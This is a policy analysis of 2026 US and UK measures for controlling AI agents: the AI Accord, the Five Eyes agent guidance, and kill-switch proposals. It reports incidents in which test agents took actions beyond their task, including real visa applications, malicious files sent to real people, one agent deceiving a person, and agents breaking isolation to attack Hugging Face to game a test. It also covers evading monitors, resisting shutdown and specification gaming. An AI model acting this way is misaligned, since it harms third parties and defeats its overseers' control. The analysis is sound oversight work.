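Each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models during training and use, and ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An internal team would check that this monitoring worked, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator would also assess it. A committee of independent board members would receive reports from both and make sure the company fixed any problems.

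The promise about hacking is a clear commitment against loss of control, and its wording is broad enough to cover an escape from a test, as in the Hugging Face attack. The board committee is useful too, because managers responsible for a failure can easily ignore an auditor who reports only to them. But as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, the Accord lets each company choose its auditor and does not prescribe a test method. It also lacks the Illinois law's rules on auditors' fees and financial interests, and does not require companies to publish the results.

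Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices* reports that the original text had no penalties or deadline, and that Senate Majority Leader John Thune thought Congress would eventually have to legislate. The signatories conceded that it might make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

### What Jay Clayton's task force has done

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. He had already rejected a pause in AI development because other countries would continue, according to WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The force's other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael, the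 Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

Its first case arrived within days. Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but found the real one when the practice form failed to load. The applications were incomplete, and officials processed none of them.

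The task force responded that companies had an obligation to disclose such incidents immediately and correct them. Its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). A task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one, but a developer that remembers the June export order may not want to risk refusing.

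The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Michael took charge of building a system for laboratories to report breaches and jailbreaks. The members did not discuss new laws or rules. The next day, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

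On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which will coordinate prosecutions and serve as the department's contact with Clayton's group. The founding memorandum, described in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, deals mainly with misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudulent companies, and much less with models that act against their developers' wishes.

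At a meeting on 12 November, Michael reported progress on national standards for incident reports. The members also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December. If it lapses, companies will have more reason to withhold the reports the task force wants.

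Officials then added deadlines to the Accord, which had none. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI, agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have held the board committee's first meeting. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards to audit against. There is still no penalty for missing these deadlines.

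Clayton's charter requires him to propose ways to strengthen the federal response to incidents using existing legal powers, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. If his February report stays within that limit, it can help officials learn of incidents sooner. But when a company refuses to act on an incident, officials would still have to look for the power to compel it in laws such as the export statute.

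## What the Five Eyes security agencies advise

The agencies that defend government networks in five allied countries published detailed advice on keeping AI agents under control before the White House asked AI companies for new promises in September 2026. The advice is voluntary, but it is more practical than most of the bills before Congress and is meant for ordinary organisations that use AI as well as for developers.

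### Who the agencies are

The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership between the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its main text on AI agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026. The directorate wrote it with five other agencies: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the NSA in the United States, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of the UK and New Zealand. Apart from CISA, which is a civilian agency, each is or belongs to its country's signals intelligence service, which intercepts communications.

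The agencies describe the guidance as general material and accept no liability for losses from relying on it. It carries no penalties, and no regulator enforces it. It has no compute threshold, so it applies equally to agents built on small, cheap models and those built on frontier models.

Guidance like this can still gain some force indirectly. A government department can require its suppliers to follow it, and a court could consider it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. CISA can issue binding directives to US civilian agencies, but this document isn't one.

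### From attacks on AI to the behaviour of AI

In November 2023 the British centre and CISA, with partners from many other countries, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. They wrote mainly for companies that build AI systems, and their main concern was attackers who might poison the training data, steal the model, or write an input that made it misbehave. They largely recommended the same measures as for any other software, such as checking suppliers, protecting valuable files and planning for incidents. They also advised developers to restrict the actions a model could trigger, such as changing files, but they focused mainly on protecting AI systems.

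The NSA and its partners took a similar approach in their April 2024 guidance on deploying AI systems and their May 2025 guidance on protecting those systems' data.

The 2026 guidance follows the same four stages as the 2023 guidelines: design, development, deployment and operation. It still treats AI security as part of ordinary cyber security, but it now recognises that an agent can do damage without an attacker. It says agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, bypass instructions in order to reach an objective, or misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down. The US Senate bill S. 2938 calls much the same behaviour "scheming".

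This shift is partly due to changes in the technology. In 2023, most AI systems only produced text or images for a person to use. An AI agent holds passwords and takes actions, so its mistakes can cause harm before anyone notices them.

### Five kinds of risk

The agencies divide the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented case:

| Risk | What can go wrong | The agencies' example |
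|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job requires, or an attacker takes over its identity. | An attacker compromises a minor tool and uses a purchasing agent's authority to approve payments. |
| Design and configuration | Designers check permissions only once, or fail to separate one system from another. | A customer-support agent keeps relying on an old permission after an attacker compromises its scheduling software. |
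| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, deceives people or obeys a malicious request. | An agent that installs updates also deletes firewall logs, because an employee with no authority to order this asks it to. |
| Structural | Errors spread through connected agents and tools. | Agents hand tasks back and forth until the system is overloaded, then accept each other's invented results. |
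| Accountability | Nobody can work out why something happened. | Several agents make a wrong payment between them, and their logs don't reveal which one caused the error. |

Behaviour is the category closest to loss of control. It includes specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. The agencies give the example of an agent that has to keep a system running as much as possible and turns off security updates because they require a restart.

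The agencies remain closer to their earlier concerns than these passages suggest. Attackers cause the harm in the first three examples, including the one for behaviour. The agencies are also mostly concerned with damage that a company's security team already deals with, such as outages, stolen data and false payments. They are not trying to prevent the catastrophes that the US state laws address.

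### The central advice

For now, the agencies want organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They suggest that organisations first consider whether a simpler tool would do, or whether they could drop the task.

The agencies advise any organisation that goes ahead with using agents to give each one only the access it needs for its job. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, so that other systems can check which agent is making a request. An agent should not be able to change its own permissions, and its access to anything powerful should expire when the job is finished.

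The agencies say the system's designers or operators should decide which actions require human approval, and should never leave that choice to the agent. They recommend requiring approval wherever a mistake would have serious consequences, for example before an agent resets a system, sends data out of the network or deletes critical records.

Logs should cover the agent's actions, the tools it used and the information it retrieved, and the agent should not be able to edit them. Monitoring software should flag any difference between what the agent was supposed to do and what it did. Operators should be able to interrupt a task and return the system to an earlier state. When a situation is unclear, the agent should stop and refer it to a person. In follow-up advice on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again asked organisations to ensure they can halt agents and reverse their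 actions.

The agencies acknowledge that agents already support critical work in infrastructure and defence, which is not low-risk. They recommend putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security methods mature. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, helped write that advice. The advice seems hard to reconcile with Defense Secretary Hegseth's statement four months earlier that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

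### An agent that maintains servers

Suppose a manager at a company with 200 servers gives an agent full administrator access to maintain them and tells it to minimise downtime. Installing a security update usually means restarting the server, which counts as downtime, so the agent turns updates off. Uptime improves, but the servers become easier to attack, even though nobody hacked the agent and it had permission for everything it did.

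If the company followed the guidance, it would start the agent on a smaller job. The agent might first read performance data and suggest repairs, then install updates on a few test servers that hold no customer data. Its instructions would set a deadline for installing updates and forbid it to turn updates off. Its account could install approved updates but not change the update settings, edit logs or extend its own access. A person would approve each restart of a live server.

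If an employee asks the agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", as in the agencies' example, the agent's account can't delete the logs, and the request waits for someone to review it. If an update crashes a server, the company restores the previous version. If the agent starts sending data to an unfamiliar address, the monitoring software blocks the connection, suspends the agent and alerts a person.

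Human approval works well at this size. If each server restarts once a month, someone approves about ten restarts per working day and can look at each one properly. A company with 20,000 servers would need about 1,000 approvals a day. At two minutes each, this would take five people working full time, and the reviewers would probably start approving restarts without checking. The agencies suggest that several agents could jointly approve actions of moderate risk, leaving people to review the most serious ones. This saves time, but agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake.

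The company would gradually give the agent more freedom as its record improved. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent may behave better when it is being tested. The agencies also concede that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Tight permissions and the ability to undo changes are therefore more valuable than a successful trial, because they limit the damage even if the company was wrong to trust the agent.

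The guidance makes more than 100 recommendations without ranking them. A bank could work through the list, but a small firm probably couldn't. The British centre's shorter advice, reprinted in New Business, is to start small, apply existing security practices from the beginning, and plan how to respond if agents fail, are misused or can no longer be controlled.

A minor but real case of specification gaming became public in August. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The user had not approved any of this. The assistant seems to have been working for a customer, so the gym had no chance to limit its permissions or approve its actions. Most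 of the agencies' advice is for organisations that run agents, and it is less useful to those dealing with someone else's agents.

### The June 2026 warning

The heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued a short joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), on 22 June. They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both cyber attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months", they wrote.

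That sentence doesn't specify what will arrive within months. CyberScoop took it to mean that hacking abilities like those of the best restricted models would become broadly available within the year, despite companies' efforts to limit access. That reading is reasonable, and similar fears had led the US government to restrict two of Anthropic's models ten days earlier.

The statement is mainly about cyber attacks. The next day, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre described the danger as frontier AI's ability to find and exploit software weaknesses with unprecedented speed and scale (*Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*, 2026). That is mainly a concern about misuse, so the statement is weak evidence that the agencies expect to lose control of AI within months, though its famous sentence might suggest this when read alone.

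The defences do overlap. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following month, Hugging Face had to respond much as it would have if a criminal had directed them. Quicker software updates and better monitoring help whether or not a criminal is behind an attack.

### MI5's warning about autonomous systems

Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, addressed loss of control more directly in his annual speech on 16 October 2025. He said MI5 needed to consider future risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". According to The Independent, he called it "reckless" to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, but said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

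McCallum was describing a possible future threat in a speech that dealt at length with terrorism and hostile states. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the UK Parliament's upper house, quotes him but notes that nobody is certain how likely loss of control is or how serious it would be. His remarks are good evidence that the intelligence services take the idea seriously enough to work on it, but not of how likely it is.

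### The AI Security Institute's tests

Nine months after the speech, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models for dangerous capabilities, found that agents it was testing had targeted real people. AISI cannot legally require a developer to submit a model or delay a release, though some parliamentarians want an emergency power to shut AI systems down.

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. The team contained the incident within about an hour. The institute's investigators then reviewed 122 runs and found that 10 of them included a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

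The runs involved seven models, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Agents contacted real people with malicious files, planted hidden instructions to manipulate AI coding systems, and left accounts that later agents could reuse. In one sequence, Mythos 5 behaved in a sustained and potentially deceptive way towards a real person, although nobody had specifically told it to. AISI said this was the clearest example of such behaviour it had seen.

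AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape from a closed environment. It had also turned off the developers' cyber safety filters. Civil Service World notes that neither company sells its model in that configuration, and that AISI asked people to interpret the incident with "caution and nuance". According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), the agents' attempts failed and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

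Agents took unsanctioned actions in about 8% of the runs. This rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the agents were trying to solve a hacking challenge without their usual safeguards, and most people never ask an agent to hack anything. It matters more that some agents extended a test to strangers without being instructed to. This is closer to loss of control than to misuse, though AISI was able to stop them.

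AISI's technical paper dates the activity to 25–28 July, so it may have continued for up to three days before anyone noticed. Such a delay is a good argument for the monitoring that the Five Eyes guidance emphasises. The guidance also recommends human approval before an agent sends data out of the network. AISI needed to allow internet access to see how agents behave online, but it could have limited them to a list of permitted addresses.

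The incident also drew the attention of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which can impose fines. In October the ICO confirmed that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI about the recent testing and deployment of agents. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". But the ICO's data protection powers would not cover an agent that damaged a server without touching anyone's personal data.

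### Rules for the agencies' own AI

British intelligence agencies have more freedom in using AI than most organisations they advise. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International on 3 November 2026, finds that the law can exempt the agencies from safeguards on data protection, human rights and equality. It also finds serious gaps in the Investigatory Powers Act, the main surveillance law. The group wants Parliament to ban some uses of AI, especially in automated decisions. President Biden's 2024 framework set some such limits for American agencies.

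Privacy International's legal findings are stronger than its account of what the agencies do, because anyone can check the exemptions in the statutes. The agencies' work is secret, and Privacy International notes that the public can't use freedom of information requests to ask about it. The group had to rely on leaked documents, procurement notices, officials' public statements and assumptions drawn from other countries. It concludes that the agencies are probably using AI to summarise and translate material, profile people and identify targets, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

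The ICO's *Guide to Intelligence Services Processing* explains that the UK intelligence agencies have their own data protection rules, in Part 4 of the Data Protection Act 2018. Part 4 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they significantly affect someone, but the agencies can set this restriction aside when national security requires it.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, oversees the agencies' use of surveillance powers. At a 2025 event covered by Computer Weekly, he said that rapid developments, especially in AI, were transforming public authorities and creating "new and growing challenges". He said this before Privacy International published its findings, so he was not responding to them. Officials would probably cite Part 4 and the commissioner's oversight in their defence, but the public cannot learn from either which AI tools the agencies use or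 who checks the results.

New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security has considered reviewing how the country's intelligence agencies use AI, or plan to, and its *Global AI frameworks and regulation* was background research for the proposed review. Unlike Privacy International, which is outside government, a watchdog with access to secret files could check whether an agency limits its AI agents' access, keeps proper logs and has people approve important actions, as the Five Eyes guidance recommends.

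## Emergency power to shut AI down: the American bill and the British amendment

The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to make sure they can stop their own AI agents, but the advice is not binding. In 2026 lawmakers in Washington and London proposed letting a minister order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would apply to companies that sell access to the most expensive models. In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill that would work mainly through data centres. The American bill is still in committee, and the British government has resisted the amendment.

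### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyber attacks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the internal evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". The agents were supposed to work separately inside a closed environment, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a message board and exchanged some 70,000 messages and files over several days before anyone noticed. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

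Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reported that the models were trying to get the test's answer sheets. METR, a research group that investigated the attack, concluded in August that the models seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. On both accounts, they attacked an outside company to do better on the test.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. It disclosed this on 21 July, and Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on 23 July. The text they published is dated 13 July, so they wrote it before they could have known of the agents' role, which may explain why it fits the incident so poorly.

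### Who the American bill covers

H.R. 9917, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US market prices for cloud services. California's SB 1047 had a similar cost test.

The company must operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It is exempt if it offers the system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

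The revenue test is ambiguous. In California's SB 53 the $500 million is a company's total revenue, but in this bill it is revenue "from such technology". If that means a single model, one released in March 2027 would not count until 2028, because it earned nothing in 2026, and by then its developer might have replaced it. If it means all of a company's covered models together, there would be no such delay. The Secretary could settle the question fairly quickly, since the bill requires new definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

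### What the companies would have to be able to do

Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require gentler measures for less serious cases. These could include slowing the model down, giving it less computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving a service that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. Such measures would be useful for a model that hospitals or banks rely on, but the Secretary would not have to require them.

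The binding rule is due after 90 days, but CISA has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for how to shut a model down. Companies could therefore be required to have a shutdown switch three months before the government publishes its advice on how to build one.

The bill also doesn't require companies to test the switch. The Secretary must verify that a company has obeyed a shutdown order by inspecting its premises or records, but that check comes after the emergency. The Secretary could add drills to the annual rule, and probably should, because a company that has never practised a shutdown can't be sure the switch works.

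### Four kinds of incident

The government's power to intervene depends on a "covered incident". There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a model down, or interference with it;
- conduct by the model that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
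- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of loss of control include a model that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context", changes its safety restrictions without permission, subverts monitoring, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the second kind of incident requires harm, and its threshold for harm is well below California's for a catastrophic risk. The other three would let the government act before harm occurs, but they have no minimum severity, so they could also cover minor faults. The Australian assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed is a borderline case. If it ran on a covered model, a lawyer could argue either that it pursued an unintended goal or that it used bad means to pursue the goal its user gave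 it.

Sabotage is different because the bill doesn't say who must commit it. An employee who disabled the shutdown system would trigger the power even if the model wasn't involved. That seems sensible, because a company that can no longer stop its model is in danger whoever is to blame.

### From the report to the courts

A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it, as is usual in California. If the bill had applied in July, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August to report the attack, 22 days after it ended. The Secretary could act on information from other sources, such as the victim, but in July the victim did not know whose agents were responsible.

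The Secretary may order the company to act if, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred. The response must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and can include a complete shutdown. The Secretary does not need a judge's approval, and neither of the other officials has a veto.

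The company must then preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell users about the order where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Keeping the weights allows investigators to find out what went wrong and the company to restore the model later. It also means that a dangerous model continues to exist and could be stolen.

A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it, but must keep obeying it in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer in that time, the petition fails. The company also has 60 days from the order's issue to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

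The bill sets no time limit on an order and no procedure for lifting one. The Secretary must report to Congress on every order, but has no deadline for doing so. If orders expired after two weeks unless a court extended them, the Secretary could still act in an emergency, and a temporary measure could not become permanent through neglect.

### Whether the bill would have reached the July attack

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, claims that the bill "addresses the problems" of both the Hugging Face attack and the June jailbreak dispute that led the government to use export law against Anthropic. Both claims are doubtful given the bill's text.

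Each of the four kinds of incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began during a structured test. The government could argue that the test didn't extend beyond its closed environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. That argument is reasonable, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" or require it to be controlled. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on the task they had been given in the test.

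A second difficulty arises if OpenAI had not released the model, because the bill covers companies that offer "such technology" to others. OpenAI sells access to other models and would easily meet the revenue requirement on them, but it may not have offered the model used in the test to anyone. Lieu's office says the model responsible was GPT-5.6 Sol. Broadband Breakfast, citing Roll Call, says the test used an unreleased model. Both could be right if the agents ran on more than one model, in which case an order might have applied to only some of them.

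The exemption for tests is useful because testers deliberately try to make models deceive people and resist shutdown, and a company that had to report every time they succeeded would have a reason to test less. But lawmakers could limit the exemption to behaviour that stays inside the test environment. The government could then act if a model escaped, without penalising the company for careful testing.

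The bill fits the Anthropic case even less well. None of its four kinds of incident covers a jailbreak, which is a weakness that someone might exploit. The bill allows an order only once an incident "has occurred", whereas the sponsors' release describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, repeats this mistake by saying that the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe. A similar phrase in the bill concerns the milder measures that companies might have to prepare, not the government's power to issue orders. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI more accurately describes an order "when a serious incident occurs".

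The text and the release differ less than they seem to on loss of control, because a model that hides even one action from its monitors triggers the power, even if nobody has been hurt. They differ widely on misuse, because officials who learned that a model would help anyone design a biological weapon would have to find another law to act under.

### Fines and revenue

The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders. Before imposing a fine, the Secretary must hold a hearing and consider factors such as the company's good faith and whether it disclosed the violation itself.

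Anthropic has said that its revenue is running at more than $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day, and later press reports give higher figures. At that rate, the larger fine would be about 16% of a day's revenue and the smaller one under 2%. If the order covered a single model that earned over $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, the company would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines for disobeying.

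Companies would probably still obey a shutdown order. A company that switches off a model loses revenue but saves the cost of running it. More importantly, the Secretary could ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, and executives who defied a judge would face worse than a fine. In June Anthropic switched off its two best models within hours of receiving a letter whose legal basis was uncertain. The fine may matter more if a company obeys slowly or only in part, and $20 million a day is a modest price for a few days' delay.

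Under another clause, which could cause more trouble, a technical defect that leads to a violation doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is a normal allowance for paperwork, but it applies to the whole section, including the duty to carry out an emergency order. Read literally, it would excuse a company whose switch failed during a real emergency if the company repaired the switch within that time.

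### Copies that the developer doesn't control

An order under H.R. 9917 would not stop copies that run outside the developer's control. SB 1047 explicitly excluded such copies from its shutdown duty, and although H.R. 9917 does not, the result would be much the same.

A developer that only publishes its weights for download may not be covered, since downloading a file is not much like using a "hosted service". A large cloud company that runs a published model for customers could be covered if it earned $500 million from doing so. A small host, a university or a criminal running the model would not be covered. The Secretary must consider how developers make weights available when updating the definitions, so a later rule could cover more developers and hosts.

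Models might also copy themselves. Semafor notes that AI models have tried to do this, as well as to hide their motives and disable an off switch. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, gives similar examples in the sponsors' release, though he says they come from controlled tests. The bill counts a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as loss of control, but an order to the developer would come too late if the model had already sent those weights elsewhere.

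A copy of a large model outside its developer's control still needs a lot of expensive hardware to run, so the owners of that hardware would be better placed to stop it than the developer. The British amendment includes a separate power over data centres, which H.R. 9917 lacks.

### Kennedy's bill and the push for a vote

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has proposed a weaker bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch. This would help a developer that wanted to stop a model and otherwise couldn't, but the company alone would decide when to use the switch, so the bill would do nothing about a developer that refused.

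On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he argued Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay.

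The defeat shows little about how many senators support the idea, since one objection was enough. The attempt already had poor prospects. Stanciuc (2026) reported the day before, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that senators expected none of the competing AI bills to advance. Kennedy called his bill imperfect but necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

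Paul's question about doctors is a better objection to Kennedy's bill than to Lieu's. A firm that makes prescription software is very unlikely to meet H.R. 9917's tests of cost and revenue, but its product might run on a model that does. The doctors would not have to build a shutdown switch, but they could lose the software without warning if someone else shut down the model.

Lieu wants the House to pass H.R. 9917 before this Congress ends on 3 January. On 9 November he said that it "can be done in a lame duck session", meaning the weeks between an election and the new Congress. The bill was still with the Homeland Security Committee in late November, so passing it in time would require unusual speed.

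The bill's prospects should improve in January. On 18 November, House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the fourth-ranking position in the new majority's leadership. Moran will be one of three chairs of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a cross-party group of more than two dozen House members. According to Lau and colleagues, the group plans to quickly investigate failures of AI systems and advise Congress on how to respond. If Lieu and Moran reintroduce the bill, they could also rewrite the exemption for tests.

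### The British amendment

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres under the UK's cyber security rules for the first time. Sobel's new clause, NC12, would add a power to switch them off. Eleven other MPs signed it, from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and the independents. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, worked with Sobel on the proposal.

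Under UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), regulations "may" give a Secretary of State the power to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system that it makes available. The amendment would not create this power directly, so a government that disliked the idea could accept NC12 and never write the regulations.

The minister could use the power only in an "AI security or operational emergency", and would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

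- someone or something has compromised the security or operation of a relevant computer network;
- an AI system that a data centre makes available caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not it acted autonomously;
- the compromise is reasonably likely to cause or contribute to large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

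The British test is harder to meet than the American one in most respects. A model deceiving its developer would not be enough for the minister to act, because there would also have to be a compromised network and the prospect of a catastrophe. But the test is broader in that it covers misuse as well as loss of control, so the minister could act against a model that was helping a criminal attack the electricity grid as instructed.

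The British amendment covers an AI system only if it is available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. An unreleased model in a British data centre would not be covered, even if it escaped from a test and attacked a hospital. H.R. 9917 has a similar gap. The sponsors of both proposals seem to have had finished products in mind, although the best-known escape so far involved an unreleased model.

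NC12 requires more preparation than the American bill. Its regulations would have to require data centres to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, give ministers a secure way to contact them, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, a data centre could not reopen until it had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Failing to meet these requirements would be an offence, and officials could then close the premises or turn off the systems themselves, whereas the American Secretary could only issue orders, inspect, fine and sue.

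The minister would have to explain any shutdown order to Parliament within seven days and take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. Under the amendment, the High Court could also change or cancel the requirements and award compensation. Officials must give written notice "as soon as reasonably practicable" of action they have already taken, but only when they step in over a suspected offence. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* overstates this duty as a right to as much notice as possible before a shutdown. An operator that obeyed a shutdown order at once would have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

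### What the amendment does about superintelligence

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* claims that NC12 defines superintelligence, perhaps for the first time in any law, as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The amendment contains those words, but they have no connection with the shutdown power.

They come at the end, in a list of subjects for a report the minister must give Parliament every six months. The report must cover attacks by states and other groups, autonomous cyber attacks, and the development of AI with the three abilities that ControlAI quotes, "including systems described as" superintelligent. The word "including" makes superintelligent AI one example of a wider group, so the passage hardly defines it.

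Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said that the amendment would help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligence on British soil. The minister could discuss that belief in a report, but could not order a shutdown without a compromised network and a system already available to the public or to essential services. A ban on developing superintelligence would need different wording.

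### From the Commons to the Lords

MPs debated NC12 with more than 20 other proposals on 16 June 2026. In the debate, recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel said that having data centres in the UK allows the government to regulate them. This is the practical case for his approach, because most leading developers are American and a British minister has far more power over a data centre near London than over a company in San Francisco. For the same reason, the clause could do little about a model that served British users from computers abroad.

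The bill left the Commons without NC12. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones and the crossbencher Baroness Kidron proposed a revised version of the clause. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) for 21 August shows three main changes.

Their version would apply to AI providers as well as data centres, so the company that deploys a model would also have to prepare for a shutdown. It adds penalties of up to two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both. An emergency could also arise from any AI system operating from a data centre. This seems to close the gap for unreleased models, although the minister would have to shut down the whole data centre to stop one. The revision also introduced numbering mistakes that drafters could easily correct. The clause on written notice now refers to the prison terms instead of the emergency powers.

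Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net" that could halt a runaway system before it compromised critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. But his amendment applies only after a compromise has happened. As with the American bill, the power would become available later than its sponsor suggests, though a minister could use it after a small breach to prevent a large one.

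The government replied that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", as quoted in Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Nobody had proposed switching off all AI, so the reply did not address the actual proposal. A better argument would have been that the bill already lets ministers give directions to regulated bodies for national security purposes. Those directions might cover some of the same emergencies, but they would not provide the drills and equipment needed for a quick shutdown.

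An amendment passes in Grand Committee only if nobody objects, so the government's resistance stopped the clause there. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that the bill then moved to its report stage in the Lords, where peers can vote.

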